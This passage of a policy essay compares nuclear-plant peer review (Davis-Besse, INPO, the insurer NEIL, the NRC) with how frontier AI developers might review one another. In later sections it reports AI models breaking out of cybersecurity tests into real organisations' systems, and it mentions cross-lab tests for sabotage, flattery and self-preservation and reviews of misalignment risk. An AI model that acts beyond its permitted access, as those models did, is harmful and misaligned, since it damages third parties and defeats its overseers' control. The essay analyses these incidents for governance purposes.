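The NRC separately banned four people from the industry for five years. Two of them settled and one accepted the ban. The fourth, one of the two men with a criminal conviction, asked for a hearing. The NRC's licensing board lifted his ban because it wasn't satisfied that he had known the information was false, and the commissioners agreed. The board used a lower standard of proof than the criminal court, so its decision is hard to reconcile with his conviction.

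The government imposed all these penalties. The two men's crime was to mislead a federal agency, and misleading INPO, a private body, would not normally have broken the same law. INPO's reviewers therefore depend more than the NRC's inspectors do on people choosing to be honest.

### The insurance claim

The company also claimed on its insurance with NEIL, the operators' mutual insurer, which disputed the claim, and the two sides went to private arbitration. According to *Response to Demand for Information* (Hagan, 2007), a letter from FENOC's president to the NRC, the policy did not cover ordinary wear and tear, and the company had to show that the damage resulted from a "sudden and fortuitous event" that nobody could have foreseen.

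In 2002, FENOC told the NRC that its own failure to follow its boric acid programme was to blame. It thought that following the programme would have revealed the leak before the 2000 outage. But in December 2006, consultants it had hired for the arbitration produced a new timeline, which gave the impression that staff could not have detected the leak before the 2000 outage even if they had cleaned the reactor head.

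This mattered beyond the insurance claim. If there was nothing to detect in April 2000, the whole cavity must have formed in less than two years, between one refuelling outage and the next, and other plants might have to inspect their vessel heads more often. FENOC gave the NRC the consultants' report only after NEIL raised it as a possible safety concern. The NRC asked for an explanation in April 2007, was not satisfied with the answer and issued a formal demand in May.

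In his reply, Hagan wrote that FENOC still believed its original account and accepted full responsibility. He said no rule had required the company to hand over the report, but that it should have told the NRC sooner. He promised that staff would start screening documents from commercial disputes for safety information.

NEIL had a lot of money at stake, which gave it good reason to study the other side's evidence closely. In this case, that also helped the regulator. But an insurer usually looks this hard only after a claim, and a claim also gives the owner a reason to describe the damage as bad luck. If the arbitration hadn't involved a safety question, it might have stayed entirely private.

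### Changes at the NRC and INPO

The task force made 51 recommendations. Senior managers accepted all but two that November, according to the NRC's web page *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The deputy director who led the managers' review sorted the accepted recommendations into four categories in Paperiello (2002), *Senior Management Review of the Lessons-Learned Report*. By the spring of 2004, the NRC still had to carry out more than half of its planned actions, according to GAO.

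Most of the changes that the NRC has since described correspond to a particular failure:

| Problem at Davis-Besse | What the NRC changed |
| --- | --- |
| Plants relied on seeing deposits from a leak | A 2003 order to examine the surface of the head and test the nozzles for cracks before they leak |
| Inspectors had no training on boric acid corrosion | New training on corrosion and on questioning what a plant tells them |
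| The plant had one resident inspector for a year | A target of having permanent resident inspectors in place at least 90 per cent of the time |
| Nobody checked whether plants kept their promises | An audit of a sample of promises at each plant every three years |
| Staff overlooked events at other plants and abroad | A central group that screens new event reports every day |
| The plant put off repairs and explained away symptoms | More attention to long-standing problems and to signs of a weak safety culture |

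The 2003 order was probably the most important change, because it required plants to test the metal instead of arguing about what deposits might mean. The other changes depend more on how well people carry them out. A well-trained inspector can still believe a plausible explanation, and the 1999 reports show that writing down a long-standing problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

Two years after its event report on the corrosion, INPO published its principles for a strong safety culture. It had developed them with a group of advisers, mostly from the industry, including one who worked at Perry, another of FENOC's plants. INPO defines safety culture as the values and behaviour that make nuclear safety an organisation's overriding priority. It lists eight principles, each with several signs that a plant is following it.

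Many of these signs seem to respond to what happened at Davis-Besse. Plants should investigate anomalies thoroughly and periodically review them together, which nobody had done with the 22 internal reports that FENOC later examined. Staff should stop when they are uncertain. Senior managers' bonuses should favour safety and long-term performance. INPO also warns against relying on a few performance indicators.

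This was useful advice, and reviewers can look for such signs during a visit. But culture is harder to judge than a cracked nozzle. Davis-Besse's managers told the task force that, until workers found the cavity, they had thought their system for correcting problems was working well. They might have told a visiting team the same. INPO's document also covers the culture of plants but not INPO's own reviews. It mentions Davis-Besse as one of the events that made the principles necessary, but doesn't discuss why INPO's teams had given the plant such good grades.

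### The cracks of 2010

A later inspection at Davis-Besse tested some of these changes. The company had replaced the damaged head with an unused one from a cancelled plant in Michigan, whose nozzles were made of the same alloy. On February 28, 2010, about six years after the restart, the plant shut down to refuel. Its staff examined every nozzle by eye and with ultrasound, as the NRC now required. They found signs of cracks in 24 nozzles and small amounts of boric acid on the head, but the acid had not weakened the head.

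The cracks had appeared unusually early. The NRC mainly blamed a head temperature that was slightly higher than expected, and thought that the poor structure of the metal had probably contributed. A special NRC team checked the company's work and concluded that the head was fit to return to service. The NRC still required the company to replace it again in 2011.

Unlike in 2002, the plant found the damage before the acid had done serious harm. The NRC has said that without the inspection, the cracks could have led to a situation like the one in 2002.

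The inspections therefore found the cracks, but the company had failed to prevent them. It had saved time by fitting a second head with the same type of nozzle, which left it exposed to the same fault. It's also hard to credit peer review with much of the discovery. The staff examined the nozzles because a government order required it, and they would have found the cracks whether or not the plant's culture or INPO's reviews had improved. A better test of whether these had improved would be a fault that no rule required staff to look for, like the cavity in 2002.

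## Whether the nuclear conditions hold among AI developers

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, argues that AI developers need something like INPO because, like the utilities, they share a reputation that one careless company could ruin. An "AI Three Mile Island" could cause an "AI winter", a long slump in the industry. Each developer would still be tempted to cut corners, because its rivals would bear part of the damage.

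Even well-intentioned developers could release a dangerous system by mistake. If five developers each decide independently whether a new system is safe to release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Trout concludes that developers need some way to share information and police one another.

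Trout proposes that the government require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that encourages them to form a mutual insurer like NEIL. The insurer would become the centre of the industry's self-regulation. It could also pay for safety research that no company wants to fund alone because its rivals would benefit for free. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by large AI companies, could be a beginning but has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

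Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation. They argue that industry bodies were key to making both industries safer, and that similar bodies could put AI developers' expertise and resources to use. Five of their seven recommendations are for such bodies and two are for national regulators. The claim about nuclear power is hard to prove because nobody has separated INPO's effect on safety from the NRC's. RAND, a research organisation, also lists possible models for AI security, including an industry-led consortium that certifies companies.

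### Criticism of the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this literature is about the atomic bomb, rivalry between states and international agreements. A newer group of studies covers domestic safety regulation, including the regulation of nuclear power plants, and Hatz finds these studies quite optimistic.

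Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it changes quickly and unpredictably, that software is harder to detect than uranium, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defence of the research, but it gives no reason to copy INPO.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of AI development, cites Kapoor's objection that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve centralised control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophes. It answers that civilian nuclear power is a better parallel. This deals with centralised control, since many companies own reactors. But the other two differences remain, because a stolen AI model, unlike a reactor, can be run anywhere, and AI might do harm a little at a time across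 millions of conversations rather than in one obvious event like a meltdown.

### Shared damage from an accident

No AI accident has yet been severe enough to show whether one company's disaster would hurt the other developers, but governments' reactions to powerful models offer some evidence. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, the US government put export controls on it and on a more limited Anthropic model, Fable, for 18 days. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to only a small group at first, at the government's request. Concern about hacking therefore affected more than one company, but the export controls applied only to Anthropic's models.

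Customers can also switch AI providers far more easily than households could switch utilities in 1979. A company might gain from a rival's accident if people blamed the rival's carelessness, but the whole industry would suffer if they blamed the technology. Executives can't know in advance which one people will blame.

A shared reputation, which led utilities to inspect one another, can also encourage companies to hide problems. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

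### The number of developers

A review body would have few companies to cover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies worldwide, because training such models takes enormous numbers of scarce and expensive chips. He acknowledged that this would change if better algorithms greatly reduced the number of chips needed.

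Some of these companies are not even in the industry's existing body, the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. SpaceXAI and smaller companies are not members.

The absence of Chinese developers is a bigger gap. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that the lead of US models over foreign ones had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to between 4 and 6. He partly blamed distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. Chinese companies often let anyone download the resulting models. Even if a US review body persuaded all its members to add a safeguard, a comparable model without it might be available six months later. INPO doesn't face this problem because reactors can't be copied and distributed the way models can.

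Having only five members would also make reviews awkward. INPO can choose reviewers from many utilities, but every reviewer borrowed from another leading AI developer would work for a direct competitor.

### Competition and secrecy

Unlike utilities with regional monopolies, AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. Trout describes a race for market share that leads them to neglect rare but severe risks. Just Security describes how pressure to release new models leaves less time to build safeguards and assess dangers.

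Developers would probably be less candid with reviewers as a result. A reviewer would have to learn what an unreleased model could do, and perhaps its release date, to judge whether the company had tested it properly. Some safety methods are also commercially valuable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can make it more useful as well as safer. A company's lawyers would want to decide what a rival's engineer could see, whereas INPO's teams question staff at every level.

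Peer pressure would also be less convincing among AI developers. A utility with a regional monopoly gained little when a plant in another state shut down, so its executives had no obvious reason to exaggerate that plant's faults. An AI developer may gain customers when a rival postpones a release. An executive whose competitors recommend a delay can dismiss their advice as self-serving, and might be right. However, competitors would have less reason to go easy on one another, so they might look harder for faults than friendly colleagues would.

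Competitors can take part in peer review. The companies that bought reactors from utilities stayed in INPO even though they compete in electricity markets. By April 2026, 11 reactor vendors, including rivals such as Westinghouse and GE Vernova Hitachi, had joined its programme for suppliers, according to Camacho. But a plant owner loses little when another company copies its maintenance schedule, while an AI developer that gives away a training method could lose its lead. Using independent experts as reviewers would reduce this problem, but they would lack some of the current working knowledge that makes peers useful.

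### Agreed and measurable practice

INPO can compare plants in detail. Gallier's interview with Jeff Place describes indicators based on the performance of individual components, a plant's power history and the number of events. Staff at a plant with three reactors can compare the reactors, and a utility's head office can compare its plants with the rest of the industry.

AI reviewers have much less experience and research to draw on than nuclear reviewers do. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, no public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale. Trout notes that research on testing models for dangerous abilities, and on safely using models that may be untrustworthy, began only recently. Reviewers could easily check whether a company had run a test, but they might disagree about whether passing it meant the model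 was safe.

Protection against model theft is easier to judge. RAND has defined five security levels for AI models, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop most criminal groups and disloyal employees. Reviewers could start with areas like this one.

INPO didn't start with a complete standard either, and its early reviews went beyond its written criteria. Reviews can therefore help an industry work out what good practice is. But INPO could count scrams from the beginning, and nobody has an equally simple measure of how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon.

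The Council on Foreign Relations also argues that no money from AI companies should influence safety standards, and that the companies should pay for shared testing tools instead. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, fund INPO, the body that sets their standards. That funding hasn't kept INPO from making demanding rules, but AI developers would be defining good practice for the first time while competing to release products.

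### Minor faults as warnings

In nuclear power, small events such as the stuck relief valves before Three Mile Island are useful warnings because similar reactors fail in similar ways for decades.

AI developers also get warnings. In 2026, during a test by OpenAI, one of its models hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any developer that tests its models' hacking skills could learn from this. Hatz cites Ortega's advice that companies should decide in advance which kinds of events they must report, which would make embarrassing ones harder to explain away.

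Developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace reactors, and a new model may have abilities that the old one lacked. Years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence that the next release is safe. Deliberate misuse may give no warning, since someone planning a biological attack has no reason to cause a small incident first. Reviewers would have to rely more on tests before release and less on event reports than INPO does.

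### A regulator behind the reviewers

Peach Bottom's owner resisted INPO for years, until the NRC shut the plant down. Trout also stresses that INPO's system needs a regulator that can revoke licences, and cites research suggesting that a constant threat of stricter rules helps keep it working.

No US agency has comparable legal powers over AI developers. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major congressional proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

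| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for some unintended actions by their models |

The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be much like the NRC's resident inspectors, but most of the proposal's measures would not start for 18 months.

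Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York has enacted a similar law, which is due to take effect in January 2027. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with such laws and notes that they don't guarantee that a framework is adequate.

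The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them and, if necessary, order a model off the market. This last power is the closest equivalent to the NRC's power to close a plant, though it applies only to the European market.

The US government also intervenes without a dedicated law. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". This may frighten companies as much as the NRC frightened utilities, but it gives them less reason to act on a reviewer's finding, because they can't tell whether that would satisfy the government.

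A regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, evaluate every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, the centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would have little force unless the centre could keep up with the companies.

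With so few developers, the government might not need an INPO. The institute suggests that government assessments could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors. ARI wants permanent government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers might help later, but ARI insists they must not become a "self-regulating guild", and that only the government should judge whether a company's safety framework is good enough. This is a strong case against relying on peers alone. But the NRC's inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, so a second group of reviewers could be useful if they looked at different evidence.

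### Insurance for AI developers

AI developers have no equivalent of NEIL. Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups sell insurance for AI products, but Trout found that it covers only small and medium accidents.

Trout thinks a mutual would be better than an ordinary insurer at making developers act together. The nuclear industry's history offers only thin evidence for this. American Nuclear Insurers, which is not a mutual, already insured utilities against claims from the public when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and the more successful partnership between INPO and NEIL, a mutual, came later. But the two insurers also cover different kinds of damage, and NEIL's involvement didn't prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

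Plant owners also have an obvious reason to insure a reactor worth billions of dollars. An AI catastrophe might mainly hurt people outside the company, and a developer that would go bankrupt long before paying for all the damage has little reason to buy insurance for the rest. It may also expect the government to rescue it if the industry seems vital to the economy or national security. Trout therefore wants the law to require insurance. But a mutual with only a few members couldn't spread a huge loss widely, and it would have no past catastrophes to help it set premiums.

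### Competition law

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and Just Security reported in August 2026 that they had issued none for cooperation on AI security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) shows that the agencies were still working on a replacement in July. Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made the Frontier Model Forum's members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

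Just Security's contributors, who helped shape a bill on the subject, call antitrust fears a central obstacle to cooperation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests. Both could be right, because a company's lawyers may forbid a conversation that a court would have allowed.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would exempt some cooperation between companies from antitrust law. Companies could share information and assistance to deal with listed risks, including weapons development and the loss of human oversight. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. These notices would not be public.

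The bill would cover much of what INPO does. Its definition of assistance includes personnel, so developers could lend one another reviewers. But a company facing a lawsuit would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. It would also need internal controls on other uses of the information, which are hard to enforce on what an engineer remembers. The protection for sharing information doesn't extend to boycotts, so an insurer that, like NEIL, refused to cover non-members might create a legal problem. If a review body pressed several developers to postpone releases, the developers would probably have to notify the Justice Department before agreeing.

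The proposal became controversial that autumn. Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

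These critics have reason to be suspicious, because companies that agree to release products more slowly can also save money and protect their position. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked competition experts about such agreements. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

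Reviews of safety practices would probably carry less legal risk than an agreement to slow down, because each company could still decide for itself what to release. The agencies could say so, as they did in 2014 for companies that shared information about cyberattacks. But Just Security points out that such a statement wouldn't stop private lawsuits, and Congress passed an exemption for cybersecurity the following year.

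### Which conditions hold

| Condition | Late 2026 | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company's accident would hurt all | Partly met | A disaster could turn the public against AI, but rivals might gain from one company's mistake |
| Members are few and known | Partly met | There are about five frontier labs, but Chinese developers are only months behind |
| Members don't compete on what reviewers examine | Unmet | Reviewers could learn about a rival's unreleased models and training methods |
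| Good practice is agreed and measurable | Partly met | Security against theft has defined levels, but tests for dangerous behaviour are still new |
| Minor faults give warning of major ones | Partly met | Some incidents reveal wider problems, but new models may fail in new ways and misuse may come without warning |
| A regulator stands behind the reviewers | Partly met | The EU can order a model off its market, but the US has no federal AI regulator like the NRC |
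| An insurer prices the result | Unmet | Existing policies cover only small and medium accidents |
| Competition law permits the cooperation | Partly met | Some safety work is probably legal, but companies lack clear guidance and an exemption |

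## How a mutual review of AI developers could be set up

AI developers have already tried parts of what INPO does. Two have tested each other's models, six have agreed to exchange warnings, and an outside evaluator has worked inside several companies. These efforts give some idea of how much access companies will allow and what they want to keep private, though none amounts to an INPO plant evaluation.

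### What companies have tried so far

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's public models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the companies used simulated scenarios to test how the models handled misuse and whether they would flatter users, sabotage work or try to preserve themselves. Briefly's article of the same title adds that each company temporarily gave the other access with relaxed safety filters.

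No model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did best, while three other OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic's models were more cautious, but they often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

Each company got a rival's list of its weaknesses, and the public could read both lists. But the tests covered models that customers could already use. Neither company saw how the other trained its models, protected them from theft or decided to release them. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use. A utility that shut out INPO's reviewers would risk losing its insurance, but nothing obliged the AI companies to keep testing each other's models.

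The Frontier Model Forum's agreement involves more companies. Its members signed it in March 2025, and it covers flaws in models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities (*FMF Information Sharing*). Sharing is voluntary (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). In the Forum's *Progress Update*, members report that they have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. *Frontier Model Forum*, an article for companies that buy AI, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese companies.

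It is hard to tell how well the agreement works. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online discussion board, points out that the agreement's full text isn't public, so outsiders don't know how the Forum would enforce it, if at all. A Forum presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority about an incident within a set time. INPO combines the two, since its members report to one another but have deadlines and must act on the most important warnings.

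### Reviews by an outside evaluator

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has come closest to reviewing the whole industry. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might be misaligned. METR later reviewed Anthropic twice on quite different terms.

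| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Anthropic's report on misalignment risk | How much faster Anthropic is improving its models |
| METR's evidence | The internal version of the report | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any of it | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

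In the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have blocked publication but did not. If a company did block a review, the public might never hear of it.

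The evaluators had much better access for the second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic said it had redacted confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

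The two reviews suggest that a company will show a reviewer more if it can keep the details from the public. INPO has worked on that basis since 1979.

### Models or practices

A review body could test the companies' models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, or examine how the companies work. Testing models is easier to arrange because reviewers can work remotely, run the same tests on every model and learn few secrets. But the results go out of date when a company releases a new model, and they reveal little about mistakes inside the company. In 2026, several models broke into real companies' systems during security tests because people had set up the tests incorrectly. Reviewers who tested only the finished products would have missed those errors.

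INPO's experience suggests starting with a review of developers' practices. The first reviews could cover areas where a mistake would hurt everyone but a visitor would learn little of commercial value, such as isolating dangerous tests, preventing theft and tracking incidents. The body should also set a date for widening the scope, since WANO widened its own only after the Fukushima accident.

### The reviewers

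Engineers from other AI developers would know the work best and could take good ideas back to their own companies. But Anthropic withheld METR's best evidence from the public because it might help competitors, so Anthropic would be unlikely to show it to a competitor's engineer.

Independent evaluators avoid that problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has started giving a METR team much the same access as its own employees, and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of the company's models.

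An evaluator that works for every developer also holds confidential information from all of them. In an update on its security, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. If the same few people review every company, they may also make the same mistake in every review.

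One compromise would be to use mixed teams, as INPO does. Permanent staff with no ties to a developer could handle unreleased models and training methods. Engineers on loan from other developers could join them for less sensitive subjects, such as how a developer isolates its tests, where their experience would be most useful. Each team could also include a host peer from the company under review.

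### Time on site

An INPO evaluation takes a team of 15 to 20 people two weeks, or 30 to 40 person-weeks. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people about eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. METR therefore put about as much effort into one question as INPO puts into a whole plant. INPO can work faster because it has decades of practice and already knows the plant's data.

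A large team on a short visit can see many departments at once and compare notes every evening, while a small team that stays for months can follow a project from start to finish and is harder to mislead with appearances. AI developers change their models too often for a visit every two years to be enough, so they probably need some reviewers on site all the time. According to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware and a place to work, and can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

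Over a long stay, a resident reviewer can come to trust the company too much, as the NRC's senior resident inspector did at Davis-Besse. A review body could rotate its resident staff and also send in people who don't know the company. METR's *Updates* lists two examples of shorter work from 2026, three-week tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

### Written objectives and certification

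Reviewers need a standard to compare a company against. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that anyone can write a good one yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that talk of "auditing" is premature. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can work out standards.

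Reviewers of AI developers have good reason to begin with narrow subjects. A performance objective modeled on INPO's might read, "Models in security tests cannot reach outside systems." Its criteria could require that someone other than the test's builder has tried every network connection, that staff watch the test as it runs, and that the model's instructions state which systems it may attack. Reviewers can check all of these without a theory of how AI systems think. On harder subjects, they could use a separate label to report weaknesses that the standard doesn't yet cover, as INPO did at the Robinson plant in 1981.

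RAND's model of an industry-led consortium that certifies companies would suit security against theft, because RAND has already defined levels of protection that a company either meets or doesn't. Customers and insurers could ask for the certificate without having to read a confidential report, and the consortium could withdraw it from a company that no longer met its level.

Certification works less well where nobody can define a sensible threshold. It also gives a company that has passed little reason to improve, as the NRC's rules did before Three Mile Island. Rivals on the consortium might refuse a company a certificate to take its customers, or be accused in court of doing so. The consortium could reduce this risk by having a panel made up mostly of outsiders decide on certificates, with government observers present, as INPO does when it accredits training programmes. It could certify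 only security and leave other subjects to reviewers who expect more than a minimum.

### Whether to give a grade

Grades made INPO's findings harder for chief executives to ignore, and they could also give an AI insurer or regulator something to act on.

When an estimate falls near a threshold, developers and reviewers are likely to argue over it, and AI reviewers can't yet measure most things precisely enough to settle the argument. This happened with Anthropic's research. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version of the company's report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's own analysis of benchmark scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's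 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In its first round of reviews, a new body could give each company written findings but no grade, and have two teams privately grade the company without consulting each other. If the teams usually agreed, the body could start telling chief executives their grades. If they often differed by two points, the grades would depend mostly on who was on the team.

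### Who reads the results

Secrecy does more harm in AI than in nuclear power, because no American regulator has inspectors who can read the reports. If only the company saw the findings, nobody outside could tell a careful review from a lenient one. But full publication would have the drawbacks INPO described to GAO, and some details could help criminals or competitors.

The review body could give the company the full report, give the grade and main findings to the other members and to any regulator or insurer, and publish its overall conclusions. It could also adopt METR's rule of telling readers when a company has removed something and whether a conclusion depends on the removed material. The public can't find out even this about an INPO evaluation. To protect the rule, companies should agree before the reviewers arrive to give up any right to veto a whole review.

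### Ignored findings

METR can criticise a company in public, but the company is free to disagree, and METR has few other means of pressure. In May 2026, METR reviewed the discussion of the risks of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Among other things, METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample.

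INPO had several further steps available at Peach Bottom, from early return visits to the letter to the board, and still needed the NRC. An AI review body would have to work without an insurer like NEIL and, for now, without an American regulator that can close a company down. Members could agree to these steps in advance:

1. The company answers each finding in writing by a fixed date.
2. Reviewers return to check the fix.
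3. If the company hasn't fixed the problem, the body writes to every director.
4. If the board does nothing, the body publishes the finding, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The last step would be a poor substitute for an order to shut down, but customers and politicians would notice it. The body could also send its finding to the European Commission, which can fine the companies. Because of the antitrust problem, the body should be wary of pressing several members to delay their products at the same time.

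Reviewers need to return because companies rarely fix everything the first time. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic recreated one of the tests. The model responsible for the worst incident took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models still behaved in similar ways about 30 per cent of the time. INPO would probably still record this as a repeated finding, despite the large improvement.

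### An event report on the test incidents

Those break-ins are a good test of whether INPO's event reports would work in AI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that had built the test environment. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

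An INPO-style report could have left out the victims' names and the methods of attack. Other developers mainly needed to know what had gone wrong with the tests and what to check in their own:

| What went wrong at Anthropic | What the report could have told others to do |
| --- | --- |
| The test machines had live internet access and nobody knew | Try every connection before a test, no matter who built the environment |
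| Nobody monitored the tests in real time | Watch them live and stop any that reach the internet |
| The instructions set no limits on where the model could search | State which systems the model may attack |
| A fictional company shared its name with a real website | Check invented names against real ones |
| The organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins | Search the records of old tests and warn anyone affected |

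Anthropic later made several of these changes itself. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic详解7·30安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company had relied too much on the test environment's own settings, and it added more layers of isolation and live monitoring that can stop a test.

The dates show whether such a report would have arrived in time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems during a test, and nobody notices |
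| April | The earliest of the three other incidents at Anthropic |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins to search its records and stops its security tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and the affected organisations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its report |
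| August 5 | Meta discloses that one of its models hacked another company during a test |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| September | Google confirms that its models also entered companies' systems during tests |

INPO's deadline for the most urgent events is six working days. Counted from July 24, that would have given Anthropic until August 3. It published on July 30, so a confidential reporting system would hardly have been faster. Meta disclosed its incident six days after Anthropic's disclosure, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). If Meta ran its test before the end of July, a warning could not have prevented the incident, though it could have helped the company find it.

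The delay was in noticing the incidents. Anthropic took about three months to find the April incident and about seven to find the January one. If it had found the January incident within a week and met INPO's deadline, other developers would have had the warning by mid-February. That would have been early enough to prevent Anthropic's incidents from April onwards, and any at Meta or Google after February that had the same cause.

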